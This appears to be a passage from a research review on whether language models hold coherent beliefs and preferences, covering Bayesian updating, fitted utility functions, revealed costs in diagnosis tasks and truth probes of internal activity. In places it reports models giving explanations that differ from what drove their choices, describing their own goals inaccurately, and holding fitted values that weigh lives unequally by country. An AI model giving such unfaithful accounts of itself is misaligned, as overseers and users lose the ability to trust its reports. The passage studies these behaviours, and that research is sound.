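Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the final task. This can happen when the model's other numbers are wrong. If 40% of healthy people test positive, the right answer in the example is 33%, and the inconsistent 35% is much closer to it than the consistent 50%. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the probabilistic descriptions of the world that models give are inaccurate. The result also suggests that a model may contain more information than it can express as a list of conditional probabilities. If so, forcing it to calculate with that list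 would make its answers more coherent but less useful.

How well models appear to update their beliefs depends heavily on the measure. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a coefficient for the correlation between the changes a model makes and the changes Bayes' theorem requires, and reported that larger and more capable models scored higher. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that always changed its beliefs by exactly twice the right amount would get a perfect score.

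Models do seem to change their beliefs too much in response to new evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) followed models as they chose one experiment after another. A rational agent cannot predict which way its belief will next change, because if it expected to believe something at 70% tomorrow, it should already believe it at 70% today. A model that jumps from 50% to 80% on one result and then tends to slip back towards 60% breaks this rule. The models in the study overreacted to new data in this sense. Their stated beliefs still agreed well with those the researchers inferred from their choice of experiments, so both what they said and what they chose reflected the overreaction.

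*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same correlation in games with hidden information and found that models' updating was approximately Bayesian at first but got worse as the interaction went on. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, its probabilities drift early in the series, even though it receives no new evidence.

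Much of this may be a failure of mental arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in a simulated laboratory with invented proteins, attributes and experiments, so they could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers supplied the starting probabilities and knew exactly how each result should change them. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities and stayed accurate over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even in a harder version that has no exact formula and requires simulation.

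Developers can also train a model to update properly without having it write out the calculation. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Qiu and colleagues (2026), uses the task of recommending flights to a user whose tastes are unknown. The user may like or dislike late departures, long flights, stops and high prices to various degrees, which gives 624 possible sets of tastes. A simple program starts by treating all of them as equally likely. Each time the user picks a flight, the program rules out every set of tastes that would have led to a different choice, and it bases its next recommendation on the average of those that remain. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to imitate this program, including its early guesses, made with little evidence.

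The program treats every choice as free of mistakes, so one careless choice could make it permanently rule out the user's real tastes. A model that copied the program perfectly would have learned to update correctly for a simulated user, but it might need to allow for mistakes with a real one.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Pal and colleagues' models were older than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, and Smolin and Wilder's weaker models show the framing effects and weak connections between belief and choice that earlier work led people to expect. Yamin and colleagues found smaller violations when the same model reasoned more, and Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning and code greatly affected how models updated their beliefs. These results suggest that models have become more coherent as they have become more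 capable.

The studies also set different standards. Smolin and Wilder ask whether one number predicts a model's answers well, and a model can pass this test while breaking the rules of probability slightly in every case. The stock forecasts of 40%, 38% and 82% break those rules, but someone who knew the forecasts could still predict fairly well which bets the model would take. Chen and colleagues compare exact numbers, so small errors count against the model. Both findings can be true of one model, and which matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants to know which patients a model will flag can tolerate errors of two percentage points, but an automated trader facing an adversary might not be able to.

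The tasks also differ. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the prompt contains the whole case and nothing changes between the question about likelihood and the decision, so they do not test how beliefs respond to new evidence, where several other studies found the worst problems. Wang and colleagues' models had to judge their own answers, and abstaining may go against habits from training in a way that declining to screen a patient does not.

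Forecasts can be coherent and still be badly wrong. Incoherent forecasts can also be accurate. For example, a forecaster who gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a 15% chance of failing is incoherent, but both forecasts will score well if the bill passes. Pal and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well calibrated a model was and how consistently it acted on its confidence, with an average correlation of 0.17, but they tested only seven models, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

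It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from cleaner experiments, because Pal and colleagues tested none of the models that Smolin and Wilder tested. To help separate the two effects, researchers could offer GPT-5.6 Terra the Metaculus bets and show it the market price both before it states a probability and before it bets.

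## Experiments on whether models have stable preferences

In most of the bets and screening decisions, the prompt told the model what a gain or a loss was worth, so the results reveal little about what a model would prefer without being told. To find out, researchers ask models to choose between outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse, and check whether a single utility function fits the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and concluded that the more capable ones have coherent values. Other researchers have since questioned how much the answers depend on how the choices are presented, and whether the preferences affect anything else a model does.

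### Estimating utilities from pairwise choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, some about the model itself ("You receive a kayak") and others about the wider world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"). In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. Choosing an outcome didn't bring it about, so these are stated preferences. For most experiments the researchers repeated each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two options.

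A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers therefore used a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around a fixed average. Write $m_x$ for the average utility of outcome $x$ and $v_x$ for its variance. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

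Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 84% of the time. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the horse's average utility must be about 1 higher than the kayak's, because $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84. Suppose the model also chooses the kayak over $10 69% of the time, so the kayak's average utility is about 0.5 higher than that of the $10. The horse's average should then be about 1.5 higher than that of the $10, and the model should choose the horse over the $10 93% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no set of averages fits all three results. A computer adjusts the averages and variances of all 500 outcomes until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones.

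The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of compute. So after a random first batch, a program mostly chose pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) later applied the method to 144 scenarios, few enough to ask about all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

These utilities are more informative than a ranking because the method treats how often a model chooses an outcome as a measure of how strongly it prefers that outcome. However, if a model answered each comparison the same way every time, its choices would reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them.

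### Cycles, lotteries and model size

To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely the model's preferences were to form a cycle, the pattern that money pumps exploit. The probability was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. But many of the sets must have been easy to rank, since the outcomes ranged from an asteroid impact to the gift of a kayak. A model could rank those consistently and still contradict itself on outcomes of similar value.

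The researchers also tested whether models value lotteries at their expected utility. If a model's utility is 0 for receiving nothing and 1 for receiving $100, a coin flip between the two should have a utility of 0.5. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The same was true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each individual candidate winning.

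In another test, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utility functions were also more accurate for larger models. However, larger models often come from later generations with different training, so this does not show that size is the cause.

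Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny valuing one country's people more if asked directly. To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$, such as lives saved in one country:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

The curve is often very flat, so a slight preference can produce an extreme exchange rate. Suppose $a_X$ is 0.3 for both countries and the model chooses to save the Japanese patients 75% of the time when the numbers are equal. With a variance of 0.5 for each outcome, the difference in utility is 0.67. It takes about nine times as many American patients to offset this, because $0.3\times\ln 9$ is about 0.66. So "ten lives for one" may describe a model that moderately prefers to save patients from one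 country and whose choices depend little on the number of patients.

The Center for AI Safety, where most of the study's researchers worked, wrote in its newsletter that models were "optimizing for internally learned values". Most of the tests support a weaker claim, that the models' answers about preferences are consistent with one another. Only the free-answer test involves anything like a decision, and even there the model says what it would do in an imaginary situation.

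### Option order, wording and forced choice

The order of the options can determine a model's answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. In both orders, it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it always answered "A" at $3,000 because it was nearly indifferent. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unsure, it tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and utility functions fitted to the averages predicted held-out choices much better than those fitted without averaging.

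The car example is good evidence that GPT-4o has preferences despite its position bias. Researchers can correct for the bias by averaging over both orders, but a company that shows a model two options once, in one order, will get the biased answer.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed with the way the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the option labels and placed them after long passages of software code. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. This shows that the overall ranking is fairly stable, but many outcomes ranked close together could still have swapped places, because the correlation depends mostly on the large differences in utility.

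Forcing a choice is harder to defend, because it can produce a ranking that disappears when models are allowed a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used the same countries as the study of exchange rates and asked models to compare the value of lives on a scale. When the scale had five points, including a neutral midpoint, the scores were fairly uniform across countries. Without the neutral point, a ranking of countries appeared, much as in the original study. The models may treat the countries as equal when they can and lean slightly towards some only when they have to pick one, which would explain both results. If so, it is misleading to say that a model values these lives unequally, since it would answer or act differently if it had the option of treating them equally.

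Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes themselves. If you prefer a new treatment for a disease to a new park, you should also prefer a better version of the treatment to the same park. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of outcomes from the original list. 100 of these seven-step ladders remained after human reviewers and GPT-5.5 checked them. Each model tested then compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each, which took about 420,000 prompts per model.

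A model passes on a given ladder and comparison if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never falls as the outcome improves. The pass rates for the GPT-5.4 family were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply increase with capability.

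The test is strict because each rate comes from 20 answers, and a single changed answer can cause a failure. If each of the six steps had the same independent chance of a fall, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean a fall at only about 8.5% of the steps. But a model also passes if it chooses the ladder's outcome every time, however weak the version, so some passes reveal little about its preferences. The result is consistent with the rarity of cycles in the earlier study, because neighbouring steps on a ladder are much closer than most outcomes in a random set of three. Together, the two studies suggest that models rank outcomes fairly reliably when they are far apart but unreliably when they are close.

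Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models that estimate a person's preferences from a description. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay $500 for one item and $300 for another. To be consistent, it should also estimate that $200 would compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' answers departed so far from this rule that Ford and colleagues think no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. These judgements are about someone else's preferences, so they are not evidence about the models' own, but they show that models can give inconsistent amounts even if their rankings are sensible.

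The basic finding has held up on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. On pairs of the same kind and format that were left out of the fitting, the functions predicted 94.4% of choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

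### The costs that explain a model's diagnoses

A more realistic test does not mention preferences but infers them from decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four diagnosis problems and the same models as the group's earlier test of stated probabilities. The models again gave their probabilities and decisions in separate conversations and could defer.

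The researchers looked for the costs that best explained these decisions. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. At a probability of $p$, the expected costs of the three options are

$$\text{diagnose: } c_{FP}(1-p),\qquad \text{rule out: } c_{FN}\,p,\qquad \text{defer: } c_D.$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false diagnosis, 4 for a missed condition and 0.5 for deferring. A model that minimizes its expected penalty will diagnose when the probability of the condition is above 50%, rule the condition out when the probability is below 12.5%, and defer in between. We can therefore infer the ratios between a model's penalties from the probabilities at which it switches options.

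Real decisions are not this tidy, so the statistical model lets the agent sometimes pick a worse option. If $L(a)$ is the expected cost of option $a$, the probability of choosing it is

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{-L(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-L(b)}}.$$

In the example, the expected costs for a patient with a 30% probability are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so the agent defers 43% of the time. If every cost were ten times as large, it would defer 88% of the time. The overall size of the fitted costs therefore reflects how consistently the model chooses, and only their ratios measure its preferences.

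Yamin and colleagues then counted how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and a set of costs. They used the fitted costs and the costs the model reported, both for the problem in general and for individual patients.

| Model | Fitted costs | Reported costs, in general | Reported costs, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
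| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The fitted costs account for most decisions, which is some evidence that the models pursue coherent goals in this narrow sense. The evidence is weaker when a model nearly always does the same thing. Several models deferred in almost every case, and setting the cost of deferring close to zero is enough to fit those decisions. As in the group's earlier tests, deferring may also reflect a model's confidence in its own ability more than any cost to the patient. The fits are not sensitive to small errors in the stated probabilities, since averaging five answers instead of using one changed the estimated ratios by less than 2%.

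The models described their own goals badly. They generally rated a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. On diabetes, the costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched none of its decisions, while the fitted costs matched 98.6%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions, but this can hardly explain such a large gap. The costs that Llama reported for individual patients matched its decisions almost as well as its fitted costs did, mainly because the fitted costs did not match them very well either.

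The models only partly changed their goals when told to. After a prompt specified the three costs, the implied ratios usually moved in the right direction. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the target, Llama to overshoot, and DeepSeek R1 to move the wrong way. So a hospital that tells a model that missed cases are four times as bad as false alarms can't assume the model will act accordingly.

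Yamin and colleagues also used the fitted costs to predict how much a change of prompt would reduce the harm from wrong decisions. When the prompt specified the costs, predictions that assumed the model would fully adopt them had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 with costs fitted to the decisions made after the new prompt. Because those costs were fitted to the same decisions they explain, the second figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that the prompt mostly changed the costs rather than the beliefs.

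When the prompt supplied the true probability of disease, the decomposition worked less well. If only the model's beliefs had changed, its old costs should have predicted the improvement, but the correlation was slightly negative (−0.26). The costs had also changed, and the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. Showing a model its own earlier estimate had a similar effect. GPT-5 with high reasoning then acted in line with its fitted costs in every case, but these were no longer the costs that explained its original decisions. One possible reason is that a model given a number is more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it can decide. Because the fitted costs change with the prompt, we cannot treat them as a fixed property of the model.

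### The reason a model gives and the one that predicts its choice

A model may also be wrong about why it made a particular choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and name the attribute that mattered most to their choice. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take the drug. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The study tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

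Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and tested the estimates on 100 others. They fitted the equation

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(A)=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.3 for adherence (patients taking the drug), and $\beta_0$ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, two levels better on adherence and two levels worse on safety. The total is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.8 = 0.5, so the model should choose A about 62% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, and a model that says "adherence" has named a different attribute from the one the equation identifies.

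The equation predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the new problems, but the attribute it identified matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Reasoning raised this match rate for both GPT-5 models and Qwen on all three topics. The rate fell for Ministral, for which the researchers had to use a separately trained reasoning version.

The 61% figure makes the models look worse than they are. In about a fifth of the cases, the equation predicted the wrong option, so the attribute it identified favoured the option the model rejected, and no sensible answer from the model could match. Mismatches also count as errors even when the top two attributes are nearly tied. When Freedman and Toni considered the option the model had chosen, the mismatch rate was 42% for the quarter of cases in which the top two attributes were closest, but 11% for the quarter in which they were furthest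 apart. However, many matches could be due to chance, since on a rough calculation a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match about half the time.

The interventions are better evidence. Freedman and Toni collected 314 cases in which the attribute the equation identified differed from the one the model named, and removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the equation's attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the model's. The results were similar when they kept the attribute but set it to "medium" for both options. In these cases, the equation was usually a better guide than the model's own account to what the choice depended on, although the attribute the model named often mattered too.

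The models' reasons were not arbitrary. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. Other studies find useful information in what models say about themselves. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) examined answers in which a model had adopted a suggestion from its prompt. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion ranked an answer influenced by the suggestion above an uninfluenced one 78% of the time. Adding the model's own statement about the influence raised this to 87%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour, and help more than a different model's explanations of the same answers. This held in all five model families tested. If the explanations were only plausible stories, those written by another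 capable model should have been just as useful.

A stated reason is therefore evidence about what drove a choice, but anyone relying on it should check whether the choice changes when that reason is removed.

### Do preferred outcomes make a model try harder?

Zhou and Ackerman used their seven models' fitted utilities to test whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won a competition. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which piece was better, without knowing what the prompt had offered.

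Across 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The win rate did not rise with the difference in utility between the two outcomes. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

The same procedure could detect other influences. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the outcome fixed and told the model to work hard because the competition was important, the entry written with this appeal won 76.8% of the time. Entries written by a model told it was "world-class" at the task beat entries written by a model told it was "skilled" 61.2% of the time. The appeals also made the texts longer, by an average of 17 words for essays and 66 for incident reports, so the judges may partly have been rewarding length. But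 if models tried harder for outcomes they preferred, we would expect some change in length or style when the outcome varied too, and Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable one.

The models did respond in one case, when winning would fund something harmful. Their entries then beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. So models do not ignore what their work will lead to. The response may come from training against helping with harmful projects, which could make them write worse for harmful causes even though good causes do not make them write better.

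The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that anything a model ranks highly will work as a reward, but weaker evidence that the model has no preferences. Developers train assistants to do good work on whatever the user asks, so a model might have preferences and still work equally hard whatever the reward, just as a conscientious doctor treats patients equally well whether or not she likes them. A model might also doubt that the sponsor exists. In related work that Zhou and Ackerman discuss, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed or null. Preferences may therefore affect what a model chooses or recommends without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available, which might behave differently.

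### What a fitted utility function entitles us to say

The least ambitious use of a utility function is to summarise a model's answers. For this it only has to fit them well, and for many models it does. Researchers should still report how they obtained the answers, because a ranking of countries that appears only when the model has no neutral option is partly a result of the question's format.

Predicting new choices takes more evidence, especially when they differ more from the choices already tested. Zhou and Ackerman's 94% supports predictions about other pairs of the same kind, but not equally confident predictions about slightly better or worse versions of the same outcomes, where Ajayi and colleagues found many reversals. Predictions about a different kind of situation are riskier still. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points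 out that many studies elicit preferences without testing whether they explain behaviour in strategically different settings. In a game, for example, a model's move also depends on what it expects the other players to do, so the same preferences can lead to different choices.

If the model's credence really is 60%, its refusal of the bet fits a utility function on which losing a point is at least three times as bad as gaining one is good, because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. A single refusal can always be explained this way. The explanation becomes a useful prediction if the same ratio accounts for the model's choices at other odds and when the bet is worded differently. To call loss aversion a motive, we would also want to see it affect what the model does when nobody has offered it a bet, such as which plan it picks for a project with an uncertain budget. None of the fitted utility functions has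 yet passed a test this broad.

A preference can matter in practice without being a motive. If an aid agency requires a model to choose which of two projects to fund, a slight preference for one country will affect who gets the money, even if the model would never do anything else to help that country.

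## Looking for beliefs in a model's internal activity

A model's answers and choices often fit more than one explanation. A model that refuses a bet, for example, could have a low credence or an aversion to risk. If researchers could read the credence from the network's internal activity, they would know which it was. They have tried to do this by using probes, by altering the activity, and most recently by training language models to describe it in words.

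### How to train a truth probe

The simplest kind of probe is linear. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train one as follows:

1. Write true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", along with false ones of the same form, and label each.
2. Run every statement through the model. At one layer, record the list of numbers for the last token, the full stop, because attention can bring it information from the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B this list has 4,096 numbers.
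3. Subtract the average of these lists from each one.
4. Adjust a list of weights until the formula below gives values near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
5. Test the weights on new statements.

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list for one statement, $\mu$ is the average list and $w$ is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A total of 2 gives $p=0.88$. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because statements that lie further along it get a higher $p$.

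A good score on new statements shows that the network's activity differs between true and false statements of that kind. The difference may come from something that correlates with truth in the sample, such as how often people repeat a claim. Even if the activity carries information about truth, the later layers may not use it.

The probe's output $p$ is not the model's credence either. Suppose a model is 70% sure of each statement in some group, and 95% of them are true. Training the probe to match the labels would push $p$ towards 95% for these statements.

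### What the early probes found

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks as probes on about 6,000 labelled statements. They trained on five subjects at a time and tested on a sixth, with fairly impressive results. Burns and colleagues (2022) had wanted to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives a probe many pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. It adjusts the probe's outputs for the two, $p^+$ and $p^-$, to minimise

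$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time, but it also prevents the outputs from being credences. The penalty is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is. Burns and colleagues often found that the probe was more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers.

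Levinstein and Herrmann tried both methods on LLaMA 30B. After probes trained only on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, they added 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the science facts they would test. The probes still did badly on the negated science facts, so a probe could be trained on "The earth orbits the sun" and hundreds of negations about companies and still be unreliable on "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

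The probes trained without labels met their consistency target almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Some had only learned to detect negation. A probe that calls every affirmative sentence true and every negated one false is perfectly consistent but right about half the time.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better data would entirely solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth or falsity they are sure of, and for those statements, "true" largely coincides with "commonly believed" and "found in many textbooks". Requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1 does not isolate truth either. A probe could meet this requirement by giving a statement the probability that it is true and commonly believed, and its negation the probability that the statement is false or not commonly believed.

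Later work suggests that some failures depend on which layers researchers probe. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences about cities and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got the negations almost exactly backwards. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would do this, since "Paris" and "France" belong together even in "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. Their model was also much older, and their sentences were more varied.

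Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic appeared later in the network than those for simple facts. Even in the better layers, probes transferred poorly when checking a statement took several steps. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and sometimes made probes transfer better. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods on 16 models and found that probes which read only the last token and sort statements into two classes were less accurate and generalised worse.

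### All four criteria in one study

A probe can be accurate without meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's other criteria of coherence, uniformity and use. Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, presented in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They trained linear probes on two parts of the network. One was the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The other was single attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. Their results were:

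- **Accuracy:** large models' activity strongly distinguished true statements from false ones.
- **Use:** pushing the activity along a probe's direction reliably changed what the model did next.
- **Coherence:** this was moderate across models. The researchers measured it with calibrated probes and by trying probes on datasets other than the ones used to train them.
- **Uniformity:** probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects.

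The results were especially encouraging for attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play roughly the causal role of a belief.

This is much better evidence than the early probes gave. Its weakest part is the moderate coherence, because the early probes failed on coherence. The uniformity result also depends on diverse training data. This fits a finding by Liu and colleagues, which Poulis and colleagues describe, that probes trained on one task failed on others but generalised better when trained on more than 40 datasets. A probe that needs examples from many subjects can still be useful, but it gives less assurance about a subject unlike any of them.

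The use criterion alone does not distinguish beliefs from other internal states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the same criteria to representations of emotion found in language models. The evidence is strongest for use, because altering these representations changes behaviour systematically, but accuracy has no direct analogue for emotions. A state that makes a model write more anxiously may have a large effect without being true or false.

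### Changing the state and watching the answer

To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, researchers change that state and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose they have found what looks like the model's credence in the event from the opening bet, and they raise it from 25% to 80%. The model should now state a higher probability, accept the bet and refuse the reversed bet. It should be as willing as before to accept a fair coin toss for the same points. If only the stated probability changes, they have found something that controls the model's report. If the model accepts every bet, they may have changed its attitude to risk.

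Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, followed competing answers inside Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B as the models reasoned. A prompt might assert that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. To see which answer a state contained, the researchers copied it into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. The dominance of an answer is the share of states, across layers and positions, that produced it in this way. Subtracting the dominance of the wrong answer from that of the right one gives a score between −1 and 1. The medians for factual questions were:

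| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, asserted as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, credited to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The assertion, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
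| The assertion, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The sign of the score usually matched the answer the model later gave. The researchers then took a state that contained the answer the model had not chosen and added it to the network's activity at intervals during the reasoning. This moved the model towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance.

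These percentages don't measure how often the final answer changed. An intervention counted as a success if it shifted the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in the intended direction. If Paris led New York by 5 points before the intervention and by 4.9 after, that would count as a success, even though the model would still answer "Paris". Adding an internal state strongly associated with New York may also make the words "New York" more likely without affecting any judgement about capitals.

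Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that the models had some access to these states. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the models correctly classified the dominance of an answer to a factual question as low, medium or high 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Most steering pushes the activity in a straight line, which may be too crude for degrees of belief. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1* reproduces an experiment by Sarfati and colleagues in which Llama 3.2 1B reads a series of random numbers and predicts the next. Its predictions imply an estimate of the distribution behind the numbers. When the experimenters held one property of the distribution fixed and varied another, the model's internal states lay along a curve. A straight push could move the model off this curve into a state it never normally enters, and its behaviour there would be weak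 evidence of what it ordinarily believes.

### Translating internal activity into text

A probe can only find what its designers thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that instead produces a description in ordinary English. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers for a single token at one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the numbers.

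The researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that led up to each token. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original. If $h$ is the original list, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average list, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

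The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The training on summaries typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on general themes and on claims that recur over several tokens, which are more often true. But they could measure this only for claims about the input text, because there are no known correct answers for checking claims about the model's thinking.

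In some cases, other evidence has confirmed a description. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

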